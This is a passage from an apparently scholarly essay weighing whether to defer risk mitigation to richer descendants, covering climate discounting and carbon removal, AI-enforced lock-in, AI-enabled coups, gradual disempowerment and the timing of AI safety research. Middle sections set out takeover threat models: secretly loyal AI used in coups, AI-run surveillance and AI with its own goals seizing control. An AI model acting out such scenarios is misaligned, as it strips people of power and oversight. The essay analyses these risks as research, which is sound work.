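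The reply is right about what the 1.4% measures. But an additional loss of only 1.4% is hard to believe for a world with no ice sheets and disrupted ocean currents, and nobody has data on how a modern economy would cope at 6°C. The 24.5% is more useful, as a lower estimate of the harms economists have managed to model. A policymaker shouldn't read it as evidence that tipping points are minor, or assume that the true figure must be as high as the 2016 one.

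### Carbon removal leaves the bill to successors

Climate scenarios often include overshoot, which CAN Europe (2021), a network of climate organisations, describes as the temperature passing a target such as 1.5°C and coming back down later. To bring it down, people would have to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit, for example by burning plants for energy and burying the carbon, or by capturing carbon dioxide directly with machines. Overshoot therefore lets people today emit more and leaves the removal to people later.

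The discount rate strongly affects how much carbon removal a scenario leaves to later generations. In *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019) used a detailed model of energy and the economy to find the cheapest way to keep total emissions up to 2100 within a set limit. They tested discount rates from 1% to 8%, several emissions limits, and different assumptions about which removal technologies would exist.

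| With a limit of 1,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per ton | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per ton | $1,093 | $289 |
| Net removal, as a share of the limit | 46% | 16% |
| Year when net emissions reach zero | 2072 | 2079 |

The mechanism is simple. At 5%, paying $1,093 to remove a ton in 2100 counts for about $22 in 2020, so the model postpones any cut that would cost more than that. At 2%, the same future payment counts for about $224, and many early cuts become cheaper than removal. The lower rate leaves later people with about 300 billion fewer tons to remove. (Net emissions reach zero later at 2%, which looks odd, but people have cut more in the early decades and have less of an excess to reverse.)

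Detailed climate models usually use discount rates of about 5% or 6%. Emmerling and colleagues suggest that about 2% would be more appropriate, partly because surveys of experts point to 2% or 3%. How much the discount rate affects the overshoot also depends on what technology people expect to have. Each extra percentage point on the rate adds about 12 percentage points to the overshoot if both ways of removing carbon are available, but less than 2 if neither is. How safe it is to rely on richer successors depends on the technology they are supposed to use.

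A defender of deferral can fairly say that the successors might be able to afford it. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, it will be about five times larger after 80 years. Removing 10 billion tons a year at $1,093 each would then take a few percent of income. That is a heavy bill, but people in that position would still be far richer than people are today. (The philosopher John Broome has proposed a different arrangement, in which present people cut emissions now and borrow from the future to pay for it.)

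But the calculation leaves out the damage from warming. A model that looks for the cheapest path within a limit on total emissions treats a ton removed in 2090 as fully offsetting a ton emitted in 2030, whatever the extra warmth does in between. Drouet, Bosetti and colleagues found in *Net zero-emission pathways reduce the physical and economic risks of climate change* that overshoot raises both the cost of cutting emissions and economic losses after mid-century. Later generations in these scenarios therefore pay for the cleanup and also live in a warmer climate.

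Developing technology to remove carbon from the air could take decades, and Cai, Judd and Lontzek found a good chance that climate damage will be costly enough to justify using it within a few decades. They argue that people deciding on research today should consider what the technology would be worth in the futures where it is badly needed, as well as its average worth. Even a plan to leave the main expense to richer people may therefore need early spending on research, so that the technology is ready for them to buy.

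### What survives a temporary overshoot

*Cost and attainability of meeting stringent climate targets without overshoot* (2021) describes a long repair phase after an overshoot and warns that some effects might not be reversible. Cooling would undo some of the harm, for example by making heatwaves less severe, but it wouldn't restore extinct species or compensate people who had died in the meantime. A melted glacier wouldn't reform just because the warming had reversed, and the higher seas would go on causing damage.

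In 2021, Paul Ritchie and colleagues used simple models of tipping elements to show that warming might cross a threshold without causing a system to tip, provided the overshoot is short compared with the time the system takes to respond. Large ice sheets and ocean currents respond slowly, so some of them might survive several decades above their threshold. Systems that respond within a few years would get much less protection from a quick return. Passing a threshold therefore isn't always the deadline, which is a serious point in favour of repair.

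But people would have to be sure that they could bring temperatures back down in time, and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues argued in 2024 that they can't be. If the climate responds more strongly than expected, the world might need several hundred billion tons of extra carbon removal to lower temperatures, and technical and economic limits might prevent removal on that scale. The researchers also found that lowering temperatures would reduce long-term risks, including sea-level rise, compared with keeping warming at its peak. So carbon removal is worth developing, but emitting more now because removal may be possible later is risky.

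### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The reasoning about information and deadlines applies to AI without much change. A small, reversible trial of a new system may be worth more than either a full release or a complete halt, if the harm from a failed trial would stay small. Research on a safeguard can be worth starting early even if a richer society will pay for most of the safeguard's use. If damage takes a while to become permanent, quick detection and a reliable way to shut a system down could make a short exposure tolerable. Economists have begun to model AI adoption with irreversible harm along these lines.

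The numbers from climate economics carry over to AI much less well. In these models, most economic growth has causes other than climate change. Dietz and colleagues, for example, take their growth and population forecasts from outside scenarios, then subtract climate damage. A government that delays climate policy can therefore expect its successors to be richer in most cases. With AI, the wealth and the danger come from the same technology, and a catastrophe could prevent the wealth from appearing.

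This difference also makes protection against AI dangers more expensive in one respect. A country can replace coal with other energy sources and keep growing, but if the only way to avoid an AI danger were to stop developing the technology, people would also lose the growth it would have brought. Climate policy is therefore a better guide to AI safeguards that preserve most of that growth than to a general slowdown.

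Scientists also know much more about climate thresholds than about AI ones, because they can measure ice sheets and study what happened in past warm periods. *Tipping points too risky to bet against* (2019) reports estimates that the Amazon could tip after losing between 20% and 40% of its forest. It had already lost about 17% since 1970. The range is wide, but a government can use it to decide what to measure and to judge roughly how close the danger is. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how capable an AI system has to be before losing control of it becomes permanent. More uncertainty about that threshold would favour more caution if people expected to locate it before reaching it, but they may learn very little until they cross it.

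Most climate losses are partial, too. In the worst case in the 2016 model, all five tipping events happen and world GDP is 38% lower than it would have been. If income per person had first grown by 2% a year for 80 years, people would still be about three times as rich as they are today. Growth discounting would be a reasonable way to value much of what they lost. They could also build sea walls, move cities and support those who had lost their homes, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to do this.

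## Whether entrenched values or power could be undone with later wealth

Lock-in would leave people alive and might leave them rich. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over the direction of civilisation. They might have 400 times our income, but whether they could use it to regain their influence depends on what they have lost and who holds it.

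According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Bales distinguished three ways in which AI could disempower people. AI systems could exercise power over them (domination), weaken their ability to get the things they want (incapacitation), or take the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Money directly remedies only incapacitation. It doesn't, for example, restore influence to people whose votes no longer decide anything.

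### How a regime could last for millions of years

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extreme lock-in technically feasible, because people could use it to build institutions that pursue chosen goals for at least millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A lasting institution would have to preserve its goals exactly, have AI systems carry them out, and stop everyone else from interfering. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build one.

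Past rulers could leave written instructions, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think about a new technology. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had learned the founders' views in detail, and start it up to rule on each new case. Keeping several copies protects the data. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of containing an error and the institution goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong answer is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and 1 in 100,000 with five. The errors have to be independent, so the institution would keep its copies in many places, where a single earthquake couldn't destroy them all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this part of the argument solid, and it needs little beyond digital AI.

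The founders also need AI systems that keep acting on the stored goals, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The problem may be easier for a dominant institution than for a company in a competitive market, because the institution could make do with AI of human ability, use slow and expensive methods, and accept small errors in how the AI understood the institution's values. But the systems might change their values as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state and have fresh copies check the experienced ones. If some argument kept changing the systems' minds, the institution could ban the argument or stop progress in philosophy altogether.

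Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure that stability could be total. They know of no convincing objection, but they can't rule out every source of change. They also warn that people probably wouldn't stay in charge if they failed to control AGI, because AI systems with their own goals might take over.

To keep rivals from interfering, the institution must start with uncontested military and economic dominance, for example if most of the world's powers agree to create it. If loyal AI systems do all the essential work, strikes and mutinies can't bring it down. It might then only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a competing power or leaving for parts of space it doesn't control.

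At the extreme, an entrenched regime could assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power comparable to that of a human brain. At that rate, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, or roughly six times average world income. If a boom made everyone 400 times richer, the same surveillance would cost less than 2% of average income, even if computing got no cheaper.

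Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued that rich societies would spend more on safety because they would miss the consumption they gave up less. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that, by the same reasoning, rich societies would also be more willing to pay for stability. Wealth could help a free society prevent lock-in, but it could also help a regime maintain it.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes a scenario in which a dominant country, company, alliance or world government writes a constitution, trains an AGI to enforce it, and makes all military and police robots obey it. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and sometimes restarts the original to check that later versions still have the same goals. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

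The regime could secure its hold on power in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who are very likely to stay in power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. If each stage had a 95% chance of success, the regime would have about a 70% chance of lasting more than 1,200 years and a 42% chance of lasting more than a million years. If it faced a 5% risk of collapse every decade instead, its chance of lasting 1,200 years would be about 0.2%. The result therefore depends on assuming that each stage can be twice as long as the last without being riskier.

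If leaders can do this, the deadline for preventing lock-in (date D in the earlier timing test) may come near the start of the first 10 years, long before anyone could tell that the regime was permanent.

### Coups, gradual loss and first claims

A few people could also use AI to seize power within a country, a possibility that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Coup plotters normally need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly, could do the same work without refusing. The plotters would need AI capable enough to replace those people, and their opponents would have to lack similar systems or fail to use them in time.

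*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone seizing power, even if each AI system does what somebody asked of it. Governments pay attention to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need them as employees and customers. As AI takes over these roles, competition pushes governments and companies to rely on people less, and people who object have less to bargain with. Elections might continue while politicians leave more of the advising, drafting and enforcing to AI.

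Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people keep substantial wealth but lose economic influence compared with AI systems. The economy could grow quickly while less and less of it served anything people wanted. For this to become permanent, AI would have to replace people in nearly all their important roles, and efforts to protect human influence would have to fail in business, culture and government at about the same time.

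The first claims on space could also have lasting effects. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, a country or company with a temporary technological lead could take unowned resources in the solar system. It could then outgrow everyone else without fighting them, because it could get perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. People on Earth could be 400 times richer than we are and still be unable to outbid the owner.

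A country might gain a lead through ordinary industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once robots can build factories and more robots, output could double every few years or even months. If output doubled every year, a country with a three-year head start would produce eight times as much as its rival. They add that authoritarian countries might grow faster because they can force a higher rate of saving or ignore environmental rules, which could shift power away from democracies.

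MacAskill extends the argument to other stars. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, possibly before the boom had made most people rich. Owners might later sell or give away some systems, but the first allocation would still greatly influence the final one. The argument depends heavily on defence having the advantage, and nobody knows whether it would.

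### What money might buy back

Rich descendants could try to bargain with whoever holds power, pay for some of the damage, or leave.

| Case | Bargain | Compensation | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced constitution | Possible only if the constitution allows amendments | Possible for lost income | Only to places the regime doesn't control |
| Coup by a small group | Possible while the rulers still need something | If the rulers agree | If the rulers agree |
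| Gradual loss of influence | Difficult, because no single party holds the power | Likely, but it may increase dependence on the state | Difficult if most countries have changed in the same way |
| First claims on space | Possible if the owners will sell | Possible for lost income | Little unclaimed territory may remain |

Even a bargain that looks possible may fail because the people who want to pay lack power. They can bargain with their money only if they can refuse to hand it over. A regime that controls the police, the courts and the banks could confiscate it, even if they are 400 times richer than people are today.

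The rulers might not want the money, either. In the earlier example, with η = 1.5 and our own consumption set at 9, utility could never exceed 2. A ruler who consumes 400 times as much as we do consumes 3,600 and has a utility of 2 × (1 − 1/60), or about 1.97, so even unlimited consumption would raise her utility by less than 2%. She might value power far more than that. A ruler who wanted resources for some huge project could be easier to pay, because her demand would have no such ceiling.

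Money has sometimes helped to end an entrenched arrangement. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, to compensate the slave owners but not the enslaved people. Parliament could already change the law, but the payment made it easier to do so. In 1862, Abraham Lincoln offered federal money to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they would free their slaves, and they refused.

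Future bargains could be easier because, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest, AI systems could enforce compromises between groups that wouldn't otherwise trust each other. Rulers often cling to power because they fear what would happen if they gave it up, so a ruler might step down in return for a guarantee of safety that her successors couldn't break. This is a reason to leave some political problems to later people, but only if the ruler wants to make a deal and the AI enforcing it is trustworthy.

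Compensating people for lost power is easier than returning it to them, but it may make the loss worse. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments funded by AI profits to rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. If a government collected those AI profits and paid everyone a generous income, people would depend on it more than it depended on them. The income might keep them out of poverty, but they would have little leverage if the payments stopped.

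Money has helped individuals get out of an entrenched regime. Between the early 1960s and 1989, West Germany paid East Germany more than 3 billion marks to release about 33,000 political prisoners. The payments left the regime in place, and they required a rich country outside its control. Under a world government, there would be no outside country to make such payments.

### Descendants who don't see a loss

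MacAskill thinks that people living under a dictator with advanced AI would be more likely to approve of the regime than to secretly hate it, because somebody would have designed them to approve. Most future minds may be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents or governments might eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. Adults could also make their own beliefs permanent. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who makes himself unable to doubt his faith.

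Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture already shapes what people want. If AI systems produced most news, entertainment and companionship, people could come to accept having little influence even without anyone altering their brains. Whoever caused the loss of influence might also have shaped people's opinions about it.

This makes willingness to pay a poor measure of the damage. In the earlier forest example, people got richer while the forest stayed scarce, so the amount they would pay to keep it rose from $10 to $81,000. Suppose people lose the right to choose their government, and each would at first pay $81,000 to get it back. Two generations later, 90% approve of the regime and would pay nothing. The average falls to $8,100, and would fall to zero if everyone approved, even though nobody has regained any political rights.

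Someone who leaves a lock-in for richer descendants to reverse is relying on them to want to reverse it. A rich society's failure to do so doesn't show that the lock-in was harmless, and the money available for reversing it could disappear as the lock-in became more complete.

A change of values isn't always a loss. Many Europeans once thought a single compulsory religion was essential, and few of their descendants would pay to bring it back. If we treated every future disagreement with us as damage, we would be trying to lock in our own opinions.

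People's approval of their situation would be decent evidence that they hadn't lost much if they could hear serious criticism and see how other societies lived, but weak evidence if the regime had chosen their preferences before they were born. Some cases will fall in between, and the usual definitions of lock-in don't settle them. Ord defined lock-in by whether key features of civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rejected that approach partly because it is unclear what it means for a being created to oppose a change to be able to make it. They look instead at whether the range of likely futures has become much smaller, but they admit that this doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a thoughtful society.

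For a decision about protection today, it makes more sense to estimate the loss from the point of view of people who can still compare both outcomes. This may give present opinions too much weight. But if we relied only on the later population's judgement, a regime could shrink the estimated damage as much as it liked by changing the population.

### What history can tell us

History is on the whole encouraging about reversing lock-in, because most regimes that tried to last forever didn't. Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. In Spain, Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor and had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles. Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections under King Juan Carlos in 1977.

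Economic development has also helped people gain power. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education because they needed an educated population. That investment was a substantial cause of the move to democracy about two generations later. A defender of deferral could reasonably ask why an AI boom wouldn't do the same.

The answer may be that those governments needed their people. An AI boom could make a country rich without giving ordinary citizens the skills or bargaining power that workers in South Korea gained. Oil-rich autocracies are probably a better comparison for a state that lives mainly on AI profits, though an imperfect one, since even they need human soldiers and officials.

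Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue that the usual causes of political change could disappear. Regimes have fallen to foreign armies, revolts and coups, or changed when a leader died and the successor wanted something different. New technology has also undermined old beliefs, as when the printing press helped spread Protestantism. A world government would face no foreign army. AI could replace disloyal soldiers, and a leader whose mind had been copied would need no successor. If all the important technologies had already been invented, new inventions would no longer disrupt the regime.

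It is uncertain how much difference any one of these changes would make. The economist Bryan Caplan considered succession by far the most important source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Both could be right, since a long-lived communist party may depend on succession more than an average dictator does. Together, they suggest that immortality alone wouldn't make most regimes permanent.

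Some arrangements have lasted without any of this technology. The United States Constitution has kept recognisable liberal principles in force for well over two centuries, despite substantial changes to it. Most of the border between Spain and Portugal still follows a treaty from 1297, though both countries have since been monarchies, dictatorships and democracies. The border shows that an early division of territory can last for centuries, which is relevant to claims on space. It also shows that one feature of a society can persist while nearly everything else changes.

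Violence can also make a loss permanent. In southern France, the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect, according to MacAskill. By 1350, Catharism had disappeared from Europe. France is far richer today, but its wealth couldn't restore a living tradition whose last followers died centuries ago.

We can't infer from these cases how long an AI-enforced regime would last, because no such regime has existed. Past reversals are good evidence that ambitious rulers overestimate how much they can control, but weaker evidence about rulers who no longer need human help.

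### Doubts about permanence

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century, named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later wrote a much fuller account, but it answers only part of the doubt. They show how an institution might stay stable once it has dominance, loyal AI systems and the will to prevent change. They expect getting the necessary powers to agree to be a bigger obstacle than the economic cost.

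To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime with a steady risk of collapse would also need to keep that risk below about 7 in 10 million per year. No human institution has come close to demonstrating such reliability. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable if it stayed on Earth and accepted complete stagnation. They think an encounter with aliens is the most likely thing to upset it over billions of years.

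Whether this doubt matters for a decision today depends largely on ρ. At ρ = 2%, a constant yearly loss that lasts a century is 86% as bad as one that lasts forever, but at ρ = 0.1% it is only about 10% as bad. Someone who gives the distant future little weight therefore doesn't have to settle whether a regime could last millions of years, because one that lasted a few generations would do nearly all the harm they count. For someone who gives it almost full weight, most of the case for acting now depends on the loss being permanent.

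Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People might organise, strike or vote against AI as they saw its effects, which could stop or reverse a trend. He also objects that societies seldom move towards disaster without serious opposition.

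This is a strong objection to treating gradual loss of influence as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect it to weaken as governments and companies need people less. If they are right, opposition would work best early, while people still had economic and political leverage. Jedlička expects the spread of AI to bring serious social conflict. He doesn't assume that opposition would end well, and he lists lock-in among the processes that could shape what follows.

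*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests separating the claim that people have little influence at a given time from the claim that they have lost it permanently. To support the second claim, someone would also have to explain why no realistic way of restoring that influence remains. By this standard, falling labour income or heavy use of AI in government could be a warning sign, but neither would prove lock-in.

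### Settling things too early

Fear that bad values will be locked in can give people a reason to lock in their own first. Someone who thinks a fascist regime might otherwise take over forever may feel that it would be reckless to wait. MacAskill notes that a fascist could reason the same way about liberal democracy.

Fear of permanent control could also bring it about. Jedlička cites the standard example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and all withdraw their money. If several powerful countries each believed that a rival was about to secure permanent control, each would have a reason to try first, even if none of them wanted world domination for its own sake.

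Power could also become entrenched for a more respectable reason, such as safety. A group of governments might set up worldwide surveillance to stop people from making bioweapons, and give AI systems the power to enforce the rules. This could prevent a catastrophe. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that once governments have paid the fixed costs of a more stable order, making it last much longer might cost little extra. The people in charge could then extend their control for reasons unrelated to bioweapons.

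Keeping the future open still requires some stability. A society that left everything open to change could vote itself into a permanent dictatorship or lose power to a small armed group. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It might, for example, forbid abolishing elections but leave nearly all other laws to the voters.

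The earlier argument about quasi-option value supports temporary rules where they would give enough protection. If governments need strict controls for 20 years, they gain little by making them permanent and lose the chance to correct mistakes. A rule that expires after 20 years unless voters renew it keeps that chance, though it could lapse at a dangerous moment. It also works only if the people who benefit from the rule don't control the process for ending it. If they do, they could use the 20 years to make sure the rule continues.

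## Which safety work is better left until later

Although the risk of a permanent loss is a reason to act early, waiting can make a protection much better. People who wait have more money and information, and they may be able to hand much of the research to AI systems that work faster and more cheaply than people. A million dollars spent on safety research today may therefore achieve only a fraction of what it would in ten years, and some of it may go to a problem that never appears. This is the strongest case for the capability version of the richer-descendants argument, which is right for some kinds of work.

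### Why early research can miss its target

Toby Ord describes the trade-off in his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He compares planning for distant dangers to being nearsighted, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help.

Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later find that AI wasn't the greatest danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. In each case, she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew more. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

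Ord also gives four reasons to do some work early. Correcting a wrong course helps more the sooner it happens. Lasting improvements, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, bring benefits for longer if they are made early. Early work can also increase how much work people do later, and he suggests that an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work. Finally, some research has to be done in sequence, as a skyscraper is built floor by floor, so many researchers working in the last year can't replace a decade of steady progress. Ord is least certain about this last reason, because the business examples he knew of required a couple of years at most.

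He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly building influence, money and skills, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. General resources keep their value because people can direct them at whatever danger turns out to matter. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is credible, or that gives a new field enough academic standing to attract others.

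This advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In the expert survey Ord used, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. Ord's own more recent median forecast is 2038. The definitions differ, but the expected date has hardly moved. The time left has fallen to about 12 years on Ord's median, or about 4 on Kokotajlo's.

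A shorter horizon weakens both sides of Ord's trade-off. Researchers can see a danger 12 years away more clearly than one 30 years away, and they can now study AI systems that already show some of the problems, so "less than a tenth" is probably too pessimistic for much of today's research. But recruiting also has less time to produce results. To turn one hour into a hundred, a movement would have to grow by about 17% a year for 30 years, or by 47% a year for 12. At the slower rate, one hour would become only about six in 12 years. Ord expected the best career advice to change over the decades from building a movement to doing specialist technical work, and on this shorter timeline, much of that change is already due.

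### When deferring everything wins

Ord's guess can be turned into a simple rule. Let m be the number of times more effective a dollar of safety spending is if people wait, including any return from investing it in the meantime. Let s be the share of the risk that falls before the later spending can work. If a dollar spent now reduces the early and late risk in the same proportion, a dollar spent later does m times as much, but only for the remaining share, 1 − s. Deferring everything is therefore better only if

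m(1 − s) > 1

Suppose later work is m times as effective as work done now, and people face a share s of the danger before the later work protects them. Working now and waiting break even when s = 1 − 1/m. At m = 10, which matches Ord's one tenth, the break-even share is 90%, so waiting is better even if people go through 85% of the danger unprotected. The break-even share is 50% at m = 2 and 99% at m = 100.

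This result favors deferral more than many people who worry about AI would expect. In the earlier example, the danger continued for 30 years and protection began in year 12, so 40% of the danger came before protection began. Later work would then need to be only about 1.7 times as effective as work done today.

But if s = 1, as it was for the single transition in that example, the left-hand side is zero, and no value of m can make up for it.

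Work done today can also come too late for some of the risk. The 1 on the right-hand side then becomes the share of the risk that the work arrives in time to reduce. This is why deferred protection in the timeline example only had to be 4.5 times as effective, rather than 6.

### Why it is usually better to do some of each

People take the best opportunities first, so the thousandth dollar usually does less good than the first, but the rule assumes they do equal good. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied to Ord partly on these grounds. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it. If a problem might take anywhere from a thousand hours to a million, going from 1,000 hours to 10,000 is about as likely to solve it as going from 10,000 to 100,000. An extra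 dollar is then worth half as much when twice as many dollars are already going to the problem.

The table shows the best share of a fixed budget to spend now if m = 10 and early work also helps with the later danger, as in the rule above. The columns differ only in their assumption about diminishing returns.

| Share of the risk that comes early (s) | Every dollar does equal good | Benefit grows with the square root of effort | Benefit grows with the logarithm of effort |
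|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.2% | 11% |
| 30% | 0% | 2% | 33% |
| 50% | 0% | 11% | 56% |
| 70% | 0% | 42% | 78% |
| 90% | Any split | 100% | 100% |

With either kind of diminishing returns, the best plan is to spend something in both periods unless s is zero or at least 90%. How much to spend early depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish, and there is little evidence about that for AI safety.

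In the logarithmic case, the best share to spend now is s × m/(m − 1), so m hardly matters once it is large. With s = 30%, the share is 33% at m = 10 and 30% at m = 100. Better methods make later work more productive, but they also let a smaller budget provide plenty of effective effort on the later problem. The logarithm can't be right for very small amounts, since it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable. In the square-root case, raising m from 10 to 100 cuts the early share from 2% to 0.2%. Someone who wants to defer nearly everything therefore has to argue both that later work will be much better and that returns diminish slowly.

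Cotton-Barratt's other argument is about who else will help. Many people will be able to work on a danger that arrives late, and they will probably be richer, but only people alive now can work on one that arrives soon. He compared safety work aimed at human-level AI within 20 years of 2015 with work aimed at AI that arrives in the following 50 years. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and these were the medians:

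- The early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one.
- Work done today was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, because people could see it more clearly.
- The later scenario would receive 10 times as much work in total.

Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra hour on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as an hour on the later one. Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that today's work attracts more work and the field keeps growing until people need the answer. In that model, an extra hour on the later scenario was worth about half as much again as an hour on the early one.

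The inputs are very uncertain. The first model gives about 0.1 with the lowest estimates and about 150 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt drew only modest conclusions, mainly that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude better than the other and that people may be neglecting the early scenario. His early period ends in 2035, and the odds of 0.22 look low next to more recent forecasts. If the odds were even and everything else stayed the same, the two models would give 15 and 3, both in favour of early work, though the amount of work on each scenario has surely changed since 2015 too.

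His reasoning also affects people who plan to save their money and give it to safety later. If their descendants are rich and spend heavily on safety, the saved dollar joins a large pool and adds little. With logarithmic returns, a dollar added to a pool ten times as large does a tenth as much to solve the problem. Better methods don't change this, because they make the rest of the pool more productive too. If the descendants spend little on safety, the saved dollar does more, but then leaving the problem to them was a poor plan.

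### What could wait for superintelligence

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a bolder kind of deferral, in which people today would work only on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). A sceptic might argue that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, so no other preparation would matter, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems better than we can.

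They agree with the sceptic about some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, money spent on searching for drugs by hand only helps for the short time until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or technology that reshapes people's preferences, since both will probably arrive late, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in them.

Other problems will arrive before AI can help solve them. AI that is good at persuasion could damage public debate before anyone has AI that can competently govern it. People might also use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because a takeover is easier when the AI has willing human partners who already hold some power. A later superintelligence couldn't easily restore the balance of power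 if those people controlled it.

Sometimes people can postpone a problem until advanced AI can help solve it. For example, governments could agree to ban settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now. A superintelligence could then help people decide how to share out space before anyone claimed it. Agreeing to a temporary ban is much easier than working out the right allocation today.

Some problems will arise late, but the chance to deal with them comes early. Governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules could affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last important one stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so a poor precedent could still apply when a boom makes space valuable.

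Besides the slow treaties and institutions discussed earlier, they point to delays caused by people. People who will make decisions during the boom may need years to learn the background. Most political terms and many chief executives' tenures also last years, so voters and boards may already have chosen the people who will be in charge when superintelligence arrives. If those leaders ignore a superintelligent adviser, it can't help much.

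Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two equally large countries are racing to build superintelligence, and one has a 20% chance of winning while the other has 80%. Using the numbers from the earlier utility example, people consume 9 today, the winner's consumption would rise to 3,600, and the loser's would stay at 9. Each country could instead accept a guaranteed share of the winner's resources equal to its chance of winning.

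| Country | Expected utility from racing | Utility from a guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of winning | 1.46 | 1.93 |
| 80% chance of winning | 1.84 | 1.96 |

Both countries gain from signing the deal before the race is decided, but afterwards the winner has no reason to sign. Similarly, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that nearly everyone within a country might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control, but that people will resist new limits once they know they can expect to gain from such a takeover. The numbers depend on leaders caring more about consumption than power, and on both sides being able to make the deal binding.

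Early work can also change when later AI becomes helpful and what kind of help it gives. Researchers could collect data and write well-defined questions now, so that AI becomes useful for a particular problem some months sooner. During a very rapid boom, those months could decide whether the help comes before the danger. Governments could change procurement and data rules that would otherwise keep officials from using the best systems. Developers could decide whether an AI adviser will flatter a politician or disagree with her, and how many people will have access to it. This work is needed even if superintelligence later does nearly all the rest.

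### Evidence that AI can do safety research

AI systems can already do some safety research, so part of the case for waiting no longer depends on forecasts. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton described in *A3* an agent that reduces safety failures in language models with very little human help. A month later, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether AI could speed up alignment research as it was already speeding up the development of new models.

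The accompanying study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had AI agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People would face a similar problem in supervising AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

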